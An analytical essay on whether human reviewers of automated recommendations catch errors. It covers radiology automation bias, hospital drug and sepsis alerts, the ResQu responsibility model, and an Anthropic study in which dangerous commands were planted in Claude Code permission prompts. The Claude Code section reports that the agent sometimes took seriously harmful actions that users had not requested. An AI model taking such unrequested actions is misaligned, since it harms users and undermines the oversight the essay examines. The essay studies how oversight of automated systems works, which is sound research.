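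Regulators are also slow. The EU delayed its high-risk rules partly so that companies would have the necessary standards and guidelines first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The Home Office promised to respond to its consultation within 12 weeks but did so almost 38 weeks after it closed. If a screening service had to wait that long for permission to correct a threshold after a software update, thousands of women could be recalled needlessly.

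Keeping numbers out of statutes would help stop the law from becoming outdated. Webster (2026), in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, warns that an act of Parliament written around one technology will soon be out of date, and proposes putting principles in the act and technical detail in codes. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, similarly proposes putting general rules in primary legislation and detail in secondary instruments. But the ICO notes that regulators usually cannot enforce a code directly and have to rely on the law behind it, which leaves their decisions open to long legal challenges. It thinks secondary legislation might be as flexible with less of that risk.

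An authority can also approve a procedure in advance instead of approving each new threshold. It could let a hospital reset its threshold the same day if the new threshold stayed within the caps and the hospital reported the change. Local staff would supply the base rate and the reviewers' error rates, and the authority would limit how much harm they could accept on other people's behalf. This answers most of the objection about local knowledge, but it doesn't help places that lack the data or skill to recalibrate.

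It is less certain that the authority would examine what it approves. A regulator approved the early HIV tests, but apparently no reason for their thresholds was published. An overworked regulator that receives hundreds of applications from developers who know far more than it does might approve nearly everything, as a reviewer with a long queue of flags might. It would be worth occasionally sending the regulator an application with a known flaw to see whether anyone notices.

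## Do reviewers who mostly approve still catch errors?

People who hold these views disagree first about how many wrong flags reviewers catch. If reviewers catch most of them, they decide what happens, and there is a good case for holding them responsible. Whoever set the threshold has in effect made the decision if reviewers catch almost none.

As the breast screening example showed, the approval rate isn't enough to tell whether reviewers catch errors. If a reviewer approves 97 per cent of flags, the other 3 per cent may include every wrong flag or hardly any. High override rates, which are common with hospital alerts, are just as ambiguous. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow an AI that disagrees with them from how well they choose when to follow it. Someone can follow the AI as often as they should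 and still do badly because they follow it in the wrong cases.

### Anthropic's test of approval prompts

In real use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). To find out whether people would notice a dangerous prompt, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

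The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, the automatic check that Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers rejected about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic's counts also show how far the two overlapped.

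| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed (6 of 116). Having them check the commands auto mode allowed would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. The testers did worse where a second check would have been most useful, perhaps because the same features made a command hard for both them and auto mode to recognise.

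There are several reasons to be careful with these results. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted. A developer with months of work on the machine might look harder, though the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent looks like fatigue, but people who reach a fiftieth prompt may also be those who click quickly from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. Anthropic was also justifying a product change, and published the study in the announcement of that change.

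The comparison also covers only one kind of error. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers rejected or auto mode blocked in the same sessions. If the testers rejected 3 per cent of harmless commands, their d′ was about 0.8. If they rejected 13.6 per cent, the same share as for dangerous commands, they could not tell the two apart at all. The false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent that Anthropic published in March suggests that auto mode did not do better simply by blocking a great deal, but the company measured that rate on other actions. Whatever the missing figures are, the testers approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands they were asked to review.

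Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work. People may be attentive when a decision is substantial and comes up rarely, or they may have more to reject, because a plan can be unsatisfactory in many more ways than a single command. The difference between the rejection rates for plans and commands therefore doesn't show that users catch a larger share of the errors in plans.

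Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

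### Wrong advice in image reading

Radiologists are a better test of what a capable reviewer can do, since they are experts who can examine the image themselves. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were correct 20 per cent of the time, the moderately experienced 25 per cent and the very experienced 46 per cent.

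This compares images where the suggestion was right with images where it was wrong, so harder images could explain some of the difference. Later studies had people read the same cases with and without AI. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial system that marked suspicious regions. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) had nine readers look for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) measured clinicians' diagnoses on cases where the AI's prediction was wrong.

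| Cases on which the AI was wrong | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: cancers it did not mark | 71% | 39% |
| Mammograms: healthy women it marked | 21% | 39% |
| Brain scans it wrongly marked: inexperienced readers | 63% | 23% |
| Brain scans it wrongly marked: moderately experienced readers | 60% | 47% |
| Brain scans it wrongly marked: very experienced readers | 63% | 63% |
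| Clinicians' diagnoses | 63% | 53% |

Among the experienced mammogram readers, detection fell most for cancers the system had left unmarked. They looked at every image, and without AI they had found most of these cancers. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. A threshold can therefore affect decisions about cases below it even when people examine every case.

False marks had the opposite effect on the same readers, who wrongly recalled fewer healthy women with the AI than without it, though they still recalled most of these women. The system marked every region that scored at least 10 out of 100, so readers may have learned that many marks meant little. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers suggest that vendors should prioritize avoiding missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks.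 They also warn against adding marks, since images with four or more took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 for images with none. This was a pilot study with ten readers and an AI that was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, so the exact percentages mean little outside it.

The clinicians in *Selective Prediction* did almost as well as they had alone, at 62 per cent, when the system withheld predictions it was unsure of. Withholding a doubtful recommendation may work better than asking people to doubt it. However, withholding predictions also increased missed diagnoses.

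Less experienced people are usually easier to mislead. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong feedback on X-ray images lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and 9.6 points among students. Radiology residents in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) chose the right next step for 84 per cent of simulated cases when the AI's estimate was right and 67 per cent when it was wrong. Residents early in their training accounted for most of that drop. A deployer that gives routine approvals to its most junior staff should expect them to catch a smaller share of errors than senior staff do in a test.

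Reviewers who accept an AI's wrong advice may have been wrong without it too, so a low catch rate doesn't necessarily mean that the AI misled them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI advice. The advice was wrong in 120 of these, and the pathologists' diagnosis matched it in 93, so they rejected wrong advice 22 per cent of the time. In 81 of those 93 cases they had also been wrong without the AI, and in the other 12 they had been right without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found clear automation bias in only about 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though it may have made the resulting errors worse.

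The distinction matters for blame. A pathologist who drops a correct diagnosis because of the AI could perhaps have been more careful. But if the slide was as difficult for the pathologist as for the AI, trying harder could not have caught the error, and telling the pathologist they are responsible will not help the patient.

### Security decisions and independent judgements

Reviewers outside medicine may have less training in the task and less at stake. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with the help of advice. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was most common among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew most. So a short introduction to AI could conceivably make reviewers more trusting without making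 them better at spotting errors.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less susceptible to automation bias. This is encouraging for trained reviewers, although conditions in an academy experiment are very different from those in a command post. The paper also notes that senior officers can cause errors by how they decide to use a system, and an unbiased operator won't necessarily prevent those errors.

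In some settings people make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Beyond AI advice* analysed ten datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with a person's own judgement, people adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time if it was right, and kept to their own view 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong.

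The 80 per cent figure overstates how often people caught the AI's errors, because it leaves out the cases in which the person had made the same mistake. The AI was wrong in about 23 per cent of all cases, but cases in which it was wrong and the person had disagreed with it made up only about 13 per cent. The paper assumes that people never change their minds when the AI agrees with them. On that assumption, they caught about 45 per cent of the AI's errors, rejected about 18 per cent of its correct answers, and approved roughly three-quarters of its recommendations overall. They clearly took part in the decision, but they were not very good at telling right advice from wrong.

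Having a person and the AI judge separately, with a second person settling disagreements, was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.5 percentage points. But it did not catch more of the AI's errors. When the first person and the AI disagreed and the AI was wrong, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose because the AI was right in most cases, and the second person accepted 71 per cent of its correct answers in disagreements. Separate judgements can therefore improve overall accuracy while letting more of the AI's errors through. The average is a poor guide for an organisation that cares most about one kind of error, such as wrongful arrests. The arrangement also requires a second person for 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

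### When errors are rare

In most of these experiments the AI was wrong far more often than a useful product would be. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the figures from Dratsch and colleagues don't carry over directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated and 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong. Research on visual search suggests that reviewers would catch a smaller share of errors at work, where the system makes fewer of them.

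People tend to miss things they seldom find. *Too Much of the Same* (2026), a paper about when AI should pass cases to people, cites a series of studies of this effect by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, beginning in 2005. A 2013 study in the series found it among newly trained airport screeners. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled cases missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. People in one of the studies missed more than half of the targets when only 10 per cent of cases were targets.

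That pattern, in which misses fall as false alarms rise, is what one would see if people were moving their own threshold. Part of the shift is sensible, since reviewers should require stronger evidence to reject a flag when flags are more precise. But a more accurate recommender also gives reviewers less reason to look hard, so they catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, which is a problem for anyone who relies on review as a safeguard. The total harm may still fall. In the lung pathology trial, people followed most of the wrong advice, but those cases made up fewer than 2 per cent of all diagnoses.

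Adding reviewers may not solve this. In the same labelling study, combining several people's judgements reduced errors in nearly every condition, but not where individuals missed most of the rare targets. If each person is more likely than not to miss an error, a majority vote is even more likely to miss it.

Cancer is rarer in real screening than in any of these tests. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes an editorial in which Wolfe says that about 0.4 per cent of women in North American breast screening have cancer. If an AI system removed half of the images without removing any cancers, the share among the rest would rise only to about 0.8 per cent.

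### How much of the outcome is the person's?

A catch rate shows whether a reviewer stops errors. One could also ask how much of what happens depends on the reviewer at all. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of this. They call it causal responsibility, to distinguish it from a person's official duties and legal liability. In the case where a system gives a yes-or-no recommendation and a person chooses the action, it is:

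person's share = uncertainty about the action once the recommendation is known ÷ uncertainty about the action beforehand

If the recommendation always settles what the person will do, no uncertainty remains and the share is zero. If knowing the recommendation is no help in predicting the action, the share is 100 per cent. Douer and Meyer measure uncertainty as entropy, a quantity from information theory. For an action that happens with probability q, it is:

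uncertainty = −q × log₂ q − (1 − q) × log₂ (1 − q)

This comes to 1 when the action is as likely as not and to 0 when it is certain either way.

Suppose a system flags 500 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer who sees only the flagged cases approves 485 of them, or 97 per cent. Before anyone knows the recommendation, the chance of action is 48.5 per cent, so the uncertainty is almost exactly 1. For a flagged case, the chance is 97 per cent and the uncertainty is 0.19. For an unflagged case, the uncertainty is zero because nobody will act. The average across all cases is about 0.10, so the reviewer's share of the outcome is about 10 per cent. At the lenient threshold in the earlier example, the near-automatic approver's share is about 6 per cent and the diligent reviewer's is about 48 per cent.

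The measure is seriously limited as a way to assign blame because it depends on how often the reviewer approves, regardless of which flags they approve. A reviewer who rejects exactly the wrong flags gets the same share as one who rejects the same number at random. It therefore measures the reviewer's influence rather than the quality of the review, and cannot replace the catch rate.

The measure is more informative when Douer and Meyer use it to predict how much a sensible person *should* contribute. They assume that the person knows how good the system is, has independent information and makes the best use of both. If the person and the system also want the same balance of errors, the person's share drops below 20 per cent once the system's d′ is more than twice the person's, and is close to zero once it is more than three times the person's. The share is often low even when the person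 formally has the final say. Douer and Meyer conclude that rules requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because they may expose a person to blame for outcomes that person hardly influenced.

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) then tested the model on 60 students. The students played factory inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed the system's classification. The overlap between the lengths of good and defective items determined how well each student could tell them apart without the system (d′). Afterwards the students rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

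| Student's d′ | System's d′ | Predicted share | Measured share | Contribution they felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The prediction failed badly only for weak inspectors with a strong system. These inspectors should have followed the light almost every time, but they overestimated their ability and intervened far too often. With the system, they reached a d′ of 2.0, worse than the 2.3 the system reached alone. A larger human share is therefore not a sign of better oversight.

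The students' sense of their own contribution closely matched the measured shares, so people whose review changes little seem to know it. They were less ready to excuse someone else. When asked whether a person helped by the strong system "remains responsible" for the classification, the weak inspectors gave an average of 4.3, although they rated their own contribution at 2.5. The two ratings come from different questions, so the gap between them proves little. Still, people could reasonably think someone can be responsible for a decision they added almost nothing to, for instance because they agreed to check it.

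In a second experiment, 30 students with a d′ of 1 worked with two systems that both had a d′ of 2.3 but different thresholds. One threshold suited the students' goals. The other was extremely lenient and flagged 65 per cent of the good items as well as nearly all the defective ones. With the lenient system, the students' measured share rose from 43 to 85 per cent, and the contribution they felt they made rose from 2.3 to 4.2. The joint d′ of students and system fell from 2.0 to 1.0, no better than the students could have done alone. Whoever sets the threshold therefore affects how much the reviewer has to decide, and a bad setting can leave nearly all the work to the reviewer even when the system is better at telling good items from defective ones.

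These shares are averages over many decisions, so they don't show who was responsible for a particular mistake. For a single event, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* proposes asking how much the person's own information shaped their belief and how reasonable their action was given everything they knew at the time.

### Finding the catch rate in a workplace

Catch rates in these studies range from about 5 per cent for tired testers to well over half for very experienced readers of brain scans. We can't tell from a general figure who decides in a particular hospital or police force, but a deployer can measure its own reviewers' catch rate.

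The most direct way to check whether reviewers still catch errors is a *seeded error test*, in which the deployer slips known wrong recommendations into a reviewer's ordinary work and counts how many the reviewer rejects. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Anthropic's experiment was a seeded error test with one planted error per person. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI that writes and tests software, recommends tracking the catch rate on planted faults over time and comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

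Ten planted errors are enough to show roughly whether a reviewer still catches mistakes. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of wrong flags will catch at least five of the ten more than 99 per cent of the time, while one who catches 5 per cent will almost never catch that many. A deployer would need hundreds of planted errors to distinguish a catch rate of 80 per cent from one of 90 per cent.

Making the test realistic is harder. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and the deployer plants errors in another ten, reviewers will meet errors 11 times as often. They will probably become more alert, so the test will overestimate the catch rate in normal work. It will also overestimate the rate if the planted errors are too obvious or if reviewers learn to recognise them. The deployer must stop any planted error that a reviewer approves before anyone acts on it. It must also include recommendations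 it knows to be correct, to measure how often reviewers wrongly override them.

Deployers can test whether reviewers catch errors without planting any by having someone else re-examine a random sample of past decisions without seeing the first verdict. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes something similar for AI-generated research and code. Companies would record whether a person reviewed each item in a sample, which defects it had, and whether those defects were found during the review or only later.

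Suppose a reviewer has approved 9,700 of 10,000 flags, and a check of the 300 rejected ones shows that 200 were wrong. The deployer re-examines 970 of the approved flags. If it finds five wrong ones, there are probably about 50 among all the approvals, and the reviewer caught 200 of 250 errors, or 80 per cent. If it finds 380, there are probably about 3,800, and the reviewer caught 5 per cent. The approval rate is 97 per cent in both cases. Because five is a small count, the true catch rate in the first case could plausibly be anywhere from 63 to 93 per cent.

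The second examiner should also have evidence that the first did not, such as a later biopsy. Another pathologist with the same slides would probably have repeated many of the 81 errors that people in the lung trial made with and without the AI.

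## Does the threshold change how reviewers behave? Evidence from hospital alerts

People who hold the three views also disagree about where a reviewer's habits come from. A doctor who dismisses a correct warning may have been careless. But if the doctor learned to dismiss all warnings after months of useless ones, whoever set the threshold helped create the habit and shares responsibility for it. Hospital drug alerts provide a good deal of evidence on this, although clinicians reject most of the alerts they see rather than approving them.

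When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software checks the order against the patient's record and may interrupt with an alert, for instance that the patient is allergic to the drug or that it interacts dangerously with another. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert. Many of these systems apply fixed rules instead of scoring each patient, but they still have thresholds, because someone decides how severe an interaction or how large a dose must be to trigger an alert.

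### Most alerts rejected, many of them rightly

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, found average override rates from 46 to 96 per cent. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled studies of drug interaction alerts and found an override rate of 79.8 per cent.

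To find out how many overrides were right, researchers had pharmacists, doctors or nurses review a sample of patients' records. The table gives results from outpatient clinics, a 793-bed teaching hospital, and six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Setting | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrong overrides per 100 alerts | Correct alerts rejected (at least) |
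|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient clinics | 53% | 53% | 25 | 34% |
| Teaching hospital | 73% | 60% | 29 | 52% |
| Intensive care | 88.5% | 82% | 16 | 59% |

The intensive care staff overrode the most alerts but made the fewest wrong overrides per 100 alerts. They do worst in the last column, which gives the lowest possible wrongful override rate by assuming that every accepted alert was correct. Few of their alerts can have been correct, so even 16 wrong overrides are a large share of the correct alerts. These figures are rough because the judges examined only 600 overrides in the outpatient study and only selected kinds of alert in intensive care.

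The judges worked from written criteria for each kind of alert. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018), another intensive care study, describes these criteria in detail. It counted an allergy override as wrong if the patient had a documented immune reaction to the drug, had not tolerated it since, and was not being deliberately desensitised to it. Two people judged each case separately, and a doctor settled disagreements.

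Judges who apply the same criteria usually agree, but the choice of criteria can determine the result. In the 2018 study, an interaction override counted as wrong if the combination put the patient at any risk of the harm in question, however rare, and all 15 interaction overrides were judged wrong. At Brigham, where the criteria included factors such as the patient's heart tracing before treatment, judges approved 82 per cent of interaction overrides. The 15 overrides in the 2018 study were also unusual cases, in which the prescriber had called the warning inaccurate. O'Sullivan and colleagues report shares of inappropriate overrides from 3.2 per cent to more than 90 per cent, and some of that spread must come from differences in the judges' criteria.

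Reviewers can be right to override most alerts when precision is low. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* examined 382 alerts of kinds that doctors frequently overrode and found that only 7.3 per cent were clinically relevant, so a perfect reviewer would have overridden about 93 per cent. At Brigham, the software warned about giving two blood thinners together when the doctor was stopping one and starting the other. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled overrides from the 62 primary care prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 68 per cent of the overrides appropriate.

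According to the 2018 study, experts have suggested that clinicians should accept at least 60 per cent of alerts. That may be a reasonable target for the people who choose which alerts to show, but it would be a bad one for prescribers. If 7.3 per cent of alerts were relevant, prescribers could reach 60 per cent only by following about seven irrelevant alerts for every relevant one.

Low precision doesn't justify every override. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that prescribers overrode 78.2 per cent of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. Judges considered only 29.4 per cent of the sampled overrides appropriate. If the sample was typical, prescribers wrongly dismissed more than half of all these alerts.

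Inappropriate overrides also appear to hurt patients. At Brigham, possible or definite injuries from the drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Most of these injuries were only possibly due to the drug, and the patient's illness might have caused them instead.

### Crying wolf

Psychologists call the tendency to ignore alarms after many false ones the *cry wolf* effect. In laboratory experiments, many people match the share of alarms they respond to with the share that are real, at least roughly, a pattern known as *probability matching*. If a quarter of the alarms are real, they respond to about a quarter of all alarms. Someone who has no other way to tell real alarms from false ones would usually do better to respond to every alarm if a miss is bad enough, and to none if it isn't.

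Matching could cause reviewers to act on fewer true cases when the threshold is lenient. Suppose that the reviewer in the worked example cannot tell correct flags from wrong ones and accepts a share equal to the precision. At the strict threshold, precision is 36.5 per cent, so the reviewer accepts 208 of the 569 true cases flagged. At the lenient threshold, precision is 8.2 per cent, so the reviewer accepts only 73 of the 888 true cases flagged. The reviewer therefore acts on 135 fewer true cases at the lenient threshold, even though it flags 319 more. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive, accepting every flag would have been better than matching at either threshold. Clinicians have other evidence, so the effect on them should be weaker.

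Researchers divide trust in an alarm into *compliance*, which means responding when it sounds, and *reliance*, which means feeling safe to attend to something else when it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while misses mainly reduce reliance, although false alarms can reduce both. Lowering the threshold may therefore lead hospital staff to ignore alerts, and raising it may lead them to watch every patient closely because they no longer trust the software to alert them. Watching every patient takes more time, but it is much safer for a patient whom the software has missed.

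*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts can also make overriding a habit, so that clinicians overlook true alerts as well. This is worse than matching a rate, because a clinician acting from habit no longer uses the evidence that would distinguish a true alert from a false one.

Brigham provides a rough test because it replaced its own record system with a commercial one in May 2015. The new system lacked the adjustments that staff had made over the years to make more of the old system's alerts correct, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* gives results for intensive care under both systems.

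| Kind of alert | Overridden, old system | Judged appropriate | Overridden, new system | Judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% | 94% | 84% | 83% |
| Drug interaction | 56% | 84% | 92% | 82% |
| Kidney | 74% | 27% | 97% | 88% |

Staff overrode more of every kind of alert in the table after the change. For kidney alerts, this seems to have been a sensible response to worse alerts. Half of the kidney overrides in the new system concerned electrolytes such as potassium, which the old system had not warned about, and the judges thought most of these alerts insignificant.

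The results for interaction alerts are more worrying. The share of overrides that were appropriate hardly changed, but staff overrode so many more alerts that wrong overrides rose from about 9 to about 17 in every 100 alerts. Seeing many poor alerts may have made staff less careful with the good ones, or the new system may have raised more correct alerts of a kind that staff had always ignored. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the alerts now appeared when the doctor signed the order instead of earlier, and the first study was small and retrospective.

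Cho and colleagues found that prescribers who received more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5 per cent of them, while the others overrode about 70 per cent. This too fits the cry wolf effect, but those with more alerts may also have had patients whose treatment was harder to change.

### A condition that few studies define

*Alert fatigue* is a decline in attention to alerts when many of them are unhelpful. It appears in nearly every discussion of overrides, but researchers rarely measure it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues, in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, which assumes the link between volume and inattention that a study of fatigue should test. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported whether the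 overrides were appropriate.

Ray and colleagues suggest that someone who has stopped reading alerts should override every kind at a similar rate, so large differences between kinds count against general fatigue. By this test the Brigham staff were still reading alerts, since under the new system they overrode 97 per cent of kidney alerts but only 2.3 per cent of alerts about drugs that older patients should not take. They might still have stopped reading the kinds of alert they had learned to expect little from, which would be just as dangerous for a patient with a true kidney alert.

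They propose defining alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences. An appropriate response means accepting a correct alert or overriding a wrong one. They present this definition as a hypothesis for others to test. It improves on counting overrides because it doesn't treat every override as a failure, but it combines the rates of accepting correct alerts and overriding wrong ones, which can move in opposite directions.

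Suppose a clinician rejects 50 per cent of correct alerts and 90 per cent of wrong ones. At the strict threshold in the worked example, 75 per cent of the responses are appropriate. The hospital then moves to the lenient threshold, and the clinician becomes so weary that they reject 80 per cent of correct alerts and 95 per cent of wrong ones. The rate of appropriate responses rises to 89 per cent because many more of the alerts are now wrong. A hospital that tracked this rate without allowing for the change in precision would conclude that things were improving while its staff missed far more real dangers. It would do better to track the wrongful override rate separately.

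A baseline is also hard to find where alerts were poor from the first day, because new staff may learn to ignore them within a week, before anyone has measured how staff first responded.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis alerts come from a numerical score, so the threshold is easier to see. Epic, whose record system had 42 per cent of the US acute care market in 2024, supplies a model that rescores each patient every 15 minutes. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the first version on 38,455 hospital stays, of which 7 per cent involved sepsis. With a score of 6 or more counted as an alert, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays and missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that 12 per cent of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients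 to find one with sepsis, even if they looked only at each patient's first alert.

Epic replied that the researchers had "picked a low threshold value", which suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It added that each health system has to set its own thresholds. But Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the researchers' threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range.

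Epic was right that the threshold should depend on who receives the alert, but a higher one would not have made this model work well. Its hit rate of 33 per cent and false-alarm rate of 17 per cent give a d′ of about 0.5. If scores follow the usual bell curves, then at a threshold strict enough to halve the false-alarm rate, the model would have found only about 20 per cent of cases, and precision would have risen only to 14 per cent. If staff had stopped trusting such alerts, the developer would be mainly responsible, because no threshold a hospital could choose would have made the alerts both useful and believable.

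The effect of a score of 6 also varied between hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that this score produced an alert in 4.9 per cent of visits at two county emergency departments in Houston. Half of those alerts gave no advance warning. An alert about something the doctor already knows may be correct, but it is still another interruption.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The encounters came from four health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own past patients. The second version outperformed the first at every site. For each system, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

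| Health system | Score that catches 60% | False-alarm rate | Base rate | Precision | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 17% | 4.1% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 29 | 12% | 6.4% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 37 | 6% | 3.5% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 35 | 4% | 1.8% | 20% | 21 |

Michigan would miss more than 40 per cent of its sepsis cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would get many more false alarms if it used Michigan's threshold of 14. Oregon's false-alarm rate was three times MetroHealth's, but its precision was higher because sepsis was more common among its patients.

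The last column is closer to what staff experience. A patient whose score stays high can trigger repeated alerts, so precision per patient makes the alerts look more reliable than they seem on the ward. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in three Boston-area hospitals, using the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. There were six false alerts for every true one when they counted each patient once, and 24 when they assessed the predictions hour by hour. If people learn how far to trust an alarm from the alarms they see, the hourly figure will shape their habits, and a committee that looks only at the per-patient figure will underestimate the problem.

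Many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after one has sounded. This reduces interruptions, but the simulation by Tuttle and colleagues suggests that it can also silence useful alerts. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early on, and an eight-hour mute can then block the alert that comes just before the illness begins. With muting, the model did barely better than chance at telling which patients would develop sepsis in the next eight hours. The hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients, and doing so might have improved the result.

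These tests show that the choice of threshold can make staff see false alarms several times as often, but they did not measure how staff reacted to the alerts. Evidence on behaviour has to come from hospitals that changed their alerts.

### What happens when hospitals remove alerts

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. Drug interaction software usually covers the whole hospital, and many of its warnings matter little in intensive care, where staff watch patients constantly. The researchers tailored the alerts to the combinations that are clinically relevant there, and the units switched to the new alerts at different times. The number of high-risk combinations given, relative to all drugs given, fell by 12 per cent, with a plausible range of 5 to 18 per cent. *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study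 Suggests* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2024) also reports that staff monitored patients better when they couldn't avoid such a combination, and that patients spent less time in intensive care.

This result is good evidence that the choice of alerts changes what reviewers do, although the trial counted dangerous combinations rather than injuries. In the earlier formula, the number of true cases acted on is p × H × (1 − a). Removing alerts can't raise the hit rate H, so if doctors had kept rejecting the same share of correct alerts, a, they would have prevented no more dangerous combinations than before. They prevented more, so they must have heeded a larger share of the correct alerts.

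Hospitals can also keep the alerts but group them into tiers that show how serious each one is. In *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) found that hospital prescribers complied more often with tiered alerts than with untiered ones. Higher compliance is good only if the extra alerts that people accept are correct. It can also be misleading when a system blocks the most dangerous orders, because nobody can override those blocks.

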